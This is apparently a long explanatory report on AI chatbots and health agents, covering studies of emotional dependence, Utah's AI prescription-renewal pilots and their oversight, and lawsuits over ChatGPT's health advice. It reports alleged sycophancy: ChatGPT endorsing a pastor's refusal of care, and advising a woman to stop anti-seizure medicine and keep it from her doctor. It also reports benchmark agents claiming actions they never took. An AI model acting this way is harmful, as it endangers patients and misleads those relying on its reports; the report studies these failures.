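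In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of the conversation, so the researchers rewrote its instructions before the main trial. This protected the participants, but it also means the main results come from a chatbot whose developers had looked for the problem and corrected it. A company that didn't read the conversations could release a chatbot with the same problem without noticing.

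The most worrying finding is that participants became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice if their chatbot either had no stored information about them or remembered earlier conversations. Participants whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that using a stored profile made the chatbot seem more like a machine, and so a less natural substitute for a person, but this is a guess. The participants had been discussing relationships. If the same thing happened with health questions, the experts they became less comfortable asking would often be doctors.

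### Turning to AI instead of people

Few people set out to replace their friends or doctor with a chatbot. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support often begins during an ordinary task. For example, a patient asks for help preparing questions for an appointment and mentions being frightened, and the chatbot responds with unexpected kindness. Next time, the patient thinks of the chatbot sooner, and because it is always available, turning to a friend who is busy or tired begins to seem like more trouble.

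OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab that included a 28-day trial, in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, while the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could choose any topic, the preference for a human fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned impersonal topics.

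The comparison between topics makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after change alone. But participants reported a preference, and someone who says they would rather talk to AI may still talk to other people. Shi and colleagues also want regulators to limit memory between emotionally supportive conversations because they think memory speeds up attachment. Akbulut and colleagues found no such effect on closeness over five days, so the case for this limit depends on what happens over longer periods.

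*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion use, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and resurveyed 439 of them after an average of 12 months. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so and to use them more for companionship later. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, which the researchers attribute mainly to spending less time with other people.

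The numbers don't fully support that explanation. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional standard deviation of chatbot interaction was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a tiny loss in well-being, roughly 0.02 standard deviations. The association between chatbot interaction and well-being that remained after accounting for time with people was larger, at 0.06, though it could be due to chance.

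A correlation also can't show what caused what. Someone whose illness keeps them indoors may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, even if the chatbot does no harm. A person who is becoming depressed may withdraw from friends before turning to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for each person's well-being at the start, but this can't account for an illness or bereavement during the year. They measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't complete that later survey, and those who did may differ from those who didn't.

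Random assignment deals with some of these problems. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but it did increase people's desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

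The trial is a useful check on the assumption that companion chatbots are addictive. But if each group had about 90 people, it would probably have missed an average effect much smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Because it was small, it could also have missed rare but serious harm. Researchers also assigned participants ten minutes of use a day, so the results may not apply to lonely people who choose to spend hours with a chatbot.

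Psychologists also disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of chatbots and robots. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful connections with these systems but found that the studies didn't demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

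Some users suffer when a chatbot changes or disappears. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some people grieve when a company updates a companion's personality. Nguyen and colleagues cite users of the app Soulmate who reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it shut down. A company could therefore hurt people who depend on its health agent by replacing the model, even with a more accurate one. This distress doesn't prove that the relationship was harmful, since people can also grieve for something that was good for them.

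### A supplement to therapy or a substitute

Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, used language models to label 5,126 posts from 47 mental health forums on Reddit. Only 1,280 of the posts compared AI with therapy. Of these, 639 called AI worse, 478 called it complementary and 163 called it better. These results support a narrower claim than the one in Drexel University's *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support*, which states that most users see AI tools as a supplement to therapy, not a substitute.

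In half of the comparisons with therapists, people rated AI as worse, and in 37% they described it as a supplement. Few people thought it was better, but some may use it anyway because it is the only option they have. Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* describes people who use chatbots as a substitute because they can't afford, reach or trust therapy.

In the Reddit posts, positive sentiment was strongly associated with the AI's help on a therapeutic task, such as reflection or coping, but only weakly with an emotional bond. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one), the associations were 0.93 and 0.12, respectively. The first figure may be partly circular, because a person who writes that a chatbot helped them cope is already praising it.

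Just over half of the posts mentioned a risk or limitation, most commonly addiction and dependence. People who used AI for companionship reported dependence most often, while reassurance loops appeared mainly among those seeking reassurance. Another Drexel University study examined more than 300 Reddit posts about depending on Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. The researchers selected posts about dependence, so their study describes the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. Neither study can show whether anyone received less care as a result.

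### Developers' tests of emotional reliance

OpenAI began reporting a test of emotional reliance in October 2025. The test checks whether a model's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* describes it as part of the standard safety checks before a release. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also reported that its updated GPT-5 model followed the desired behaviour 97% of the time in automated tests, up from 50%.

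OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) describes two tests, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. In the first, simulated users try to draw the model into bad replies over a long conversation. The second uses difficult examples to test the model against OpenAI's stricter rules for users under 18.

| ChatGPT model | Simulated long conversations | Rules for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | 0.965 | 0.927 |
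| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 0.988 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 0.961 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 0.965 | 0.927 |

Updates to GPT-5.5 Instant improved its score in long conversations, but the models that replaced it scored about the same as the original version. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol is largely comparable to its predecessor on emotional reliance, and that OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the model with real users.

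The score for long conversations is the share of individual replies that followed the rules, which can make a difference look smaller than it is. If each reply were independent, a simulated 20-reply conversation would have about a 20% chance of at least one violation at the June score, and about a 55% chance at GPT-5.6 Sol's. Real conversations should go much better, because OpenAI designed the test around cases its models had handled badly.

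A woman with diabetes could lie awake waiting for the agent's next reply even if the model scored perfectly on tests. To learn whether users are becoming dependent, a developer would have to ask them over several months how they cope without the agent and whether they still go to their appointments.

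## What review by a clinician adds, and agents that act without it

Renewing a long-term prescription gives a clinician a reason to reassess the patient. A clinician who has the records and time to read them can catch things the patient doesn't mention. Since January 2026, an AI agent called Doctronic has handled renewals for about 190 drugs in Utah, and the state plans to reduce doctors' checks in stages if the results are good. Utah has also approved an agent from Legion Health for psychiatric drugs. The planned checks are enough to find common faults but too few to rule out rare, serious ones.

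### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose a man has taken sertraline, an antidepressant, for two years and asks an agent to renew it. He says he feels great and has no side effects, and pharmacy records show he has collected every prescription on time. But a hospital diagnosed him with bipolar disorder in the spring, and this week he has slept four hours a night and quit his job. Antidepressants can trigger mania in some people with bipolar disorder, so he needs to see a psychiatrist before he gets another 90 days of tablets.

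A clinician who opened the patient's full medical record would find the diagnosis. One who phoned him might notice that he was talking fast and jumping between subjects, and his own doctor might remember him as much quieter. An agent that has only his answers and the pharmacy's records would have no reason to stop.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists a new bipolar diagnosis, a recent pregnancy and new kidney disease as examples of things a patient might not volunteer. A full record may also show that a hospital stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy's data. If the woman with diabetes takes metformin, her doctor needs a blood test to check how well her kidneys work, because she can't tell from how she feels.

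Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's Medical Licensing Board, said in Perrone's (2026) *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that patients' histories have often changed when they come back after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. The pharmacist Mohamed Jalloh told Drug Topics (2026) that psychiatric drugs may need adjusting after a sudden event in the patient's life.

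### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A patient confirms their identity, chooses a drug, answers questions about their health and pays $4. The agent uses a national pharmacy database to check that the prescription is valid, and screens for side effects and drug interactions. If it finds no problem, it proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors. The drugs on its list treat conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026) includes depression among these conditions. The agent may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

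Doctors were still approving the prescription renewals issued by Doctronic's AI system well after its launch, although news reports often call it autonomous. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of review. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, clinicians review renewals soon after the agent issues them, and in the third they check random samples. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the first phase covers 250 requests in each group of medicines and the second covers the next 1,000.

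Accounts of the second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase. The programme was still in its first phase seven months after launch.

### What the first months showed

Utah published results for the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Out of every 1,000 cases, that works out roughly as follows:

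| Outcome | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed with the renewal | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal | 22 |
| Agent sent the case to a physician | 280 |
| Physician agreed that the case needed one | 193 |
| Physician thought the agent was too cautious | 87 |

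The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Doctronic publicly cites 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. The 91% figure is therefore a better measure of how often a doctor agreed with the agent. Before the pilot produced results, Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time.

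When the first physician didn't agree with the AI, it was because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A full medical record could supply this kind of information.

About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that the company rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". That is encouraging, but in the first phase a doctor could stop a bad renewal before it reached anyone, so the lack of reported serious incidents is partly a result of the review that the state plans to reduce.

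Nonalgorithmic summarises later figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This is far below the 72% in the earlier results, so the two figures probably measure different things. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern.

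We don't know how many renewals the physicians reviewed. If they reviewed all 2,317 requests, the rate of safety concerns would be about 0.6%, but if they reviewed only 600, it would be more than 2%. Some of these patients might have come to no harm, but without a check beforehand, the agent would have sent their prescriptions to a pharmacy. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state.

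### When reviewers are rushed or defer to the agent

Physicians may agree with an agent because it is right or because they have stopped checking closely. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned the board about automation bias, which means trusting a computer's recommendation too much, but gave no data on how often this happens.

An agent's agreement rate with its reviewer can rise because the reviewer misses more errors. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 renewals and 20 are unsafe. A careful reviewer catches 16 and approves everything else, so the agreement rate is 98.4%. A tired reviewer catches only 6, and the agreement rate rises to 99.4%. The agent appears to have improved, but ten more patients get an unsafe prescription. To tell the two reviewers apart, the state could mix in test cases with known errors and count how many each reviewer catches.

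Doctors also rush prescription renewals when no AI is involved. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, clinics often put refill requests in a queue, and a covering clinician approves them without looking closely at recent tests or changes in the patient's health. An agent that asks every patient about side effects may be more thorough than a doctor who clicks through 60 requests at the end of the day.

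Even careful reviewers can fail if they have too little information. Doctronic's physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered. If the man on sertraline told the agent that he felt great, a physician reviewing his answers would read the same thing. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, reports that physicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the agent's judgement is similar to a physician's, but two physicians who read the same incomplete answers can agree and both be wrong.

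### Legion Health's steps

Legion Health is an online psychiatric clinic that has treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, as of 2 December 2026, the clinic still planned to launch its Utah pilot of an AI agent that renews prescriptions by the end of the year. The pilot is for stable patients renewing a drug they already take at the same dose, such as fluoxetine or sertraline. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* adds that patients must not have been in hospital for psychiatric care in the past year. The agent can't renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics.

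The Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* describes the process:

1. The patient learns that the service uses AI and chooses whether to take part.
2. The patient verifies their identity and prescription, then answers questions about how they are doing.
3. Any sign of suicidal thinking, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy sends the case to a licensed clinician immediately. The patient can also ask for a clinician at any time.
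4. If the answers raise no concern, the refill goes to the pharmacy. For the first 250 requests, a clinician reviews the case before this happens.
5. For the next 1,000 requests, clinicians review the cases afterwards.
6. From then on, clinicians audit a random sample each month. Legion also sends the state a detailed monthly report.

According to PYMNTS, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 for the pilot to move past each stage. Legion could therefore pass with up to 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second.

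An agent with Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail Legion's first stage, unless Legion counts disagreements differently. A doctor might fail too, if Utah's physicians disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with Doctronic's agent. A score above 98% could mean that Legion's agent is very good, that its cases are easy, or that the reviewers are too trusting.

### What 250 reviews without an error can show

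Even a perfect record in the first 250 cases would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the true rate of serious errors is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n reviews is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the serious error rate is 1.2%, the chance of finding no serious errors in 250 reviews is about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, 250 reviews without a serious error therefore rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives approximately the same limit. For 1,250 reviews without a serious error, the limit is 0.24%.

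| Reviews with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate could be much lower than these upper limits. But the calculation assumes that reviewers spot every serious error. If they spotted only half, the limits would double to 2.4% and 0.48%. It also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones, but people who volunteer for an AI pilot may be healthier or better organised than those who use the service later. When clinicians review the 1,000 requests in the second group, any error they find will already have reached a patient.

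Suicidal people who don't mention their state are even harder to detect. Suppose 1 in 500 requests comes from someone who is actively suicidal and says nothing about it. The first 250 requests would have a 61% chance of including no such person. Even 1,250 requests would include only two or three on average, too few to measure how often the agent misses them.

The reviewers might not record those cases as errors anyway. If a woman with suicidal thoughts answers "no" when the agent asks about them, a clinician reading the exchange sees only the "no". Someone would have to call patients later, or check for emergency visits and hospital stays after a renewal, to find out what happened. A doctor renewing her prescription from a queue would probably miss the danger too, though one who saw her in person might notice it.

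Monthly samples would rarely include such a case. If an agent handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one serious error in every 1,000, a 10% sample would include an error about once every ten months.

Changes to an agent make earlier reviews of it less informative. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some of its referrals overly cautious. An agent that approves more renewals might make errors that the stricter version avoided, so its developer would need to count errors again from the start. The health law scholar Michelle Mello warned, TechTarget reports, that companies may significantly change a tool after it is accepted, with less scrutiny than it got at first. Legion Health describes "fully autonomous care" as a later phase of its plans.

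### The medical board's request and the state's refusal

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a doctor must reassess the patient at every refill, and that patients who keep refilling a drug without reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

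The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a reasonable answer to the immediate risk, but the board's argument is stronger for the later phases. In June, the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of their safety.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued for the pilot in May, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and noting that a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Missing doses can also be dangerous, and researchers have linked not taking medication as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year. The office pointed out that Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a doctor's authorisation, and that telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people they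 have never met.

The comparison with existing services is the strongest part of this argument, because someone who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine. The figure for deaths is less persuasive because people miss doses for many reasons. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug. After three months, the state had no robust evidence that the pilot had helped patients.

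The office considered requiring the agent to retrieve each patient's full record or have the patient speak to a clinician by video or phone. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage these steps and record why patients decline them. One reason was that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which a full record would matter most.

But the office's proposals weaken that reason. In the same document, it called for current laboratory values before some blood thinners are released, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also proposed requiring a physician visit at about day 90 for both, and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic cites, found no public evidence that Doctronic can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. The tighter rules would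 involve a doctor again for some of the riskiest drugs and leave simpler renewals to the agent.

### Other ways to check an agent

A doctor could approve every decision permanently. In October 2026, Utah authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Permanent review avoids relying on a few hundred early cases to prove that later ones are safe. The first phase of the Doctronic pilot offers some evidence that such reviews work, since physicians questioned 9% of the proposed renewals. It doesn't show how many bad renewals they missed, and their attention might fade after years of approving nearly everything.

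Software can also check every case at little cost, such as by blocking a controlled substance or refusing a renewal if two drugs interact. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse Doctronic found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the safeguards greatly reduced the risk to typical users. Software checks work well for facts the system has, but they can't detect a diagnosis that appears only in a hospital's records. Combining checks can help, as when Ash's conversational model offered help to most of the at-risk users its classifier had missed.

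Developers can find some faults before any patient uses the agent. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers, tested 10 models in conversations with simulated patients, using the same 1,200 scenarios for each model. The models could consult a patient's health record and had 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and managing prescriptions. A panel of AI judges scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including triage and clinical safety.

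Checking that an agent completed its task isn't enough. To show why, the researchers describe two imaginary agents that receive the same request and use their tools correctly, though only the second keeps the patient safe. The first books the appointment without asking how severe the symptoms are. The second asks first, finds a risky drug interaction and arranges an urgent remote consultation.

The models differed most on triage, with pass rates from 32% for the weakest to 88% for the strongest. Agents often carried out an administrative request without checking for a medical problem. The weakest models also claimed to have taken actions they hadn't, so a patient might wait at the pharmacy for a prescription that nobody had sent. On clinical safety and accurate tool use, the strongest models failed in only 1% to 3% of cases, but some of those failures were serious, such as leaving out crisis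 resources in an emergency.

The AI judges' scores were within one point of clinicians' scores 79% to 93% of the time, agreeing with clinicians at least as closely as clinicians agreed with each other. The test can show that an agent isn't ready, and it can include far more emergencies than a small pilot would. But the patients were simulated, and in the trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients poorly predicted how real people would do, so a good score is a reason to begin a supervised trial but can't replace one.

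### Delegating the task but keeping the responsibility

*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 physicians and nurses in Germany, held from November 2025 to February 2026, about AI that carries out tasks itself. The participants expected it to reduce routine paperwork and improve the coordination of care. They also expected new work in monitoring the system, verifying its output and dealing with exceptions. One of the study's themes is "delegating action without delegating responsibility".

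Having a clinician review an agent's work saves time only if checking the work is quicker than doing it. A doctor can approve a prescription renewal in seconds if the agent has already gathered the answers. But to verify those answers properly, the doctor may need to open the record and look for the relevant blood test, which is most of the original job. Clinicians under pressure to save time may skip that step, though they remain responsible for the result.

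US interviews suggest that, until recently, most healthcare agents had little real autonomy. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers between August and December 2025, just before Doctronic launched. They found that interviewees disagreed about what "agentic" meant, and that systems sold as autonomous worked under near-total human oversight because of concerns about safety, regulation and liability.

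Both studies are small, and Mache and colleagues asked partly about systems participants had not yet used. The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals have more direct experience. Researchers could ask them how long they spent on each case, how often they opened a patient's record, and whether they checked later renewals as carefully as the first ones.

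## What lawsuits say happened

In four lawsuits from 2026, users or their families allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT gave harmful health advice or failed someone in a crisis. One man nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, and a woman with epilepsy died after stopping her medicine. Another man was hospitalized with mental health problems, and a mother lost her daughter to suicide. These accounts are allegations, and OpenAI generally responds that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. The two most detailed accounts describe months-long conversations, which researchers have rarely been able to study.

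### A pastor with blood clots

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, fell ill in 2022 and felt that doctors largely dismissed his symptoms. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he started using ChatGPT in June 2024 and used GPT-4o throughout. Its early replies were cautious. When he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, it listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and told him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such reminders became rarer the more he used it.

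By June 2025, ChatGPT was allegedly answering Winters's medical questions in religious language. He had used it for Bible study, and it had stored a note about his belief in "trusting God more". When he wrote that he was afraid, it replied that fear "feels like wisdom right now" but is "not always the voice of God". After he finished some stretches and breathing exercises, it called this "a form of worship".

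Winters had a dizzy spell at home on 4 June, and four days later another one forced him to stop in the middle of a church service. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT then allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It assured him that he was right to stay in his recliner and was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". It also approved a combination of two antidepressants, allegedly with little warning about side effects. Another message suggested that his condition would not count as serious until he had 8 to 10 more episodes.

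According to the complaint, ChatGPT missed several warning signs. On 10 June, Winters was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph of the floor between him and his recliner, and it explained how to scoot back instead of telling him to get help. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". Hours before he collapsed, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". A doctor would probably have worried about a deep vein clot, which can travel to the lungs, because Winters had barely moved for weeks.

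On 13 July 2025, Winters called an ambulance because he had chest pain and shortness of breath. Hospital staff found massive clots in both lungs. He survived but needed rehabilitation, and he says he lost his job and his home. The day after his collapse, ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to skip the rehabilitation programme and recover at home. When he said that his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go, it described her advice as "pressure".

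OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to a CBS News report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that the company also said it is an oversimplification to treat chatbots as the only explanation for people's medical decisions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model Winters used, in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

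### A woman who stopped her epilepsy medicine

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former Amazon engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. Drugs that had once controlled it stopped working, and she sometimes had several seizures a day. The fullest account of her case comes from a New York Times investigation, which 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026) summarises in Chinese. Wan began using ChatGPT in 2023 to ask about relationships, insurance and disability benefits. By 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week. She came to see it as a friend and phoned her parents less often.

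Wan then learned that she was losing her job. She was having trouble with memory and speech and feared this would make it hard to find another job, so she asked ChatGPT to help her take less lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug. Her family's lawyer, Benjamin Schenck, says the model presented itself as a "comforting and knowledgeable and warm guide", according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).

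ChatGPT allegedly wrote a schedule for a woman to cut her medication from 400 milligrams a day to nothing in about 25 days, and later sped it up. It also allegedly advised her at one point not to tell her doctor. Doctors said cutting the drug this way was unsafe and could trigger seizures, according to a summary of the investigation in The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

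As the dose fell, Wan had seizures and other symptoms, which ChatGPT allegedly described as part of her recovery. In the chat logs, she raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually it did not. After she stopped the drug, she asked whether to start again or slow down, and ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day.

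Wan died on 12 February 2026. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which means that a person with epilepsy died with no other apparent cause. Her parents sued on 27 October. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI replied that it had withdrawn the older model she used and that its newer models do better.

### Two cases about mental health

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, alleges that he went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he started consulting ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he says it helped him choose medicines and told him what doses to take. He describes its tone as reassuring, even when he decided to ignore his doctor. A pharmacist who heard that a customer was overruling a doctor about psychiatric drugs would normally treat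 it as a warning sign and ring the doctor, or at least ask why.

The fourth case concerns a young woman who died by suicide. In June 2026, CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that her mother was suing OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot's design led to her death. How serious the failure was depends on what the daughter wrote that night and how the chatbot replied. If she stated a plan and got only sympathy, the chatbot failed at something current models usually handle in tests. If she only hinted at one, the danger was much harder to detect, as with the student with the thank-you letter.

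OpenAI responded to a different family's lawsuit in May by saying that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical or mental health care, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The company also said it had kept improving the chatbot's responses in sensitive situations with advice from mental health experts.

### Earlier cases

That family's son, Sam Nelson, died of an overdose in 2025 at 19. CBS News reports that his parents allege ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal drug, with the anti-anxiety medicine Xanax. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Nelson's parents sued over drug advice two months before Winters' lawsuit, although The Next Web, citing Futurism, describes Winters' lawsuit as the first known attempt to hold a general chatbot liable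 for bad medical advice.

The best-known earlier case is that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his suicide. He had first asked ChatGPT for help with homework. Fortune (2025) reports that he mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. ChatGPT's count may be less damning than it sounds because it may include messages that offered crisis resources, which ChatGPT sometimes did. The flags are more troubling because they suggest that detection worked and the failure came afterwards. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published the post acknowledging that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

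In November 2025, six adults and one teenager, or their families, filed seven more lawsuits over GPT-4o, four of which concerned suicides, according to Fortune (2025). That month, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) described a Wisconsin man with no previous diagnosis of mental illness who spent more than 60 days in hospital with mania and delusions.

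Courts have settled few of the facts. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a judge let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Such a ruling allows claims to be heard without deciding whether they are true. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* reported that no court had yet tested the claim that reducing the drug contributed to Wan's death.

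### How far to trust the accounts

A complaint is one side's opening argument. The lawyers choose which messages to quote, and they have no reason to include a long run of sensible replies. Winters' complaint quotes a few dozen messages from more than a year of use. It mentions some facts that help OpenAI, such as the early advice to see a doctor and the emergency staff who thought he was stable, but a reader can't tell what it leaves out.

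Wan's case is better documented because reporters obtained her complete chat history, more than 270,000 messages from February 2023 until her death. Her 158 questions about reducing the drug are about 0.06% of the messages, so a lawyer could select messages to support almost any story. But the reporters, who had no stake in the lawsuit, found that ChatGPT occasionally advised her to trust her doctors and much more often failed to. Their findings are stronger evidence of what ChatGPT wrote than a complaint alone.

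Even a complete transcript doesn't show that the advice caused the harm. Winters' wife was a nurse, and people at his church wanted him to go to hospital. Perhaps he would have gone if ChatGPT hadn't given him an answer to each of them. Or perhaps he had already decided to stay at home, after years of feeling dismissed by doctors, and used the chatbot to defend that decision. Both explanations could be true, and the messages would look much the same in either case.

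The medical evidence is also less clear than the lawyers' public statements suggest. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says that he had symptoms of a pulmonary embolism for six weeks. According to the complaint, however, his doctors thought that smaller clots had possibly caused his earlier symptoms and that the large embolism developed because he had been immobile. If small clots caused the first dizzy spell, they formed before ChatGPT told him to stay in the recliner. In that case, the advice did not start the illness, but it could still have made it worse and delayed the scan that would have found it.

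It is just as hard to be sure what caused Wan's death. Stopping an anti-seizure drug can bring on seizures, and frequent seizures raise the risk of sudden death. But she was already having frequent seizures while taking medicine, so she might have died anyway. The timing in Rosenthal's case is also weak evidence, because people often start asking about psychiatric drugs when they are getting worse.

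Lawsuits also can't show how common such harm is. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to OpenAI. If 200 million people use it this way and one in ten million comes to serious harm in a year, there would be 20 cases, enough to account for the lawsuits described here. The true rate could also be a hundred times higher, because many families never see the chat logs, and many who do won't sue.

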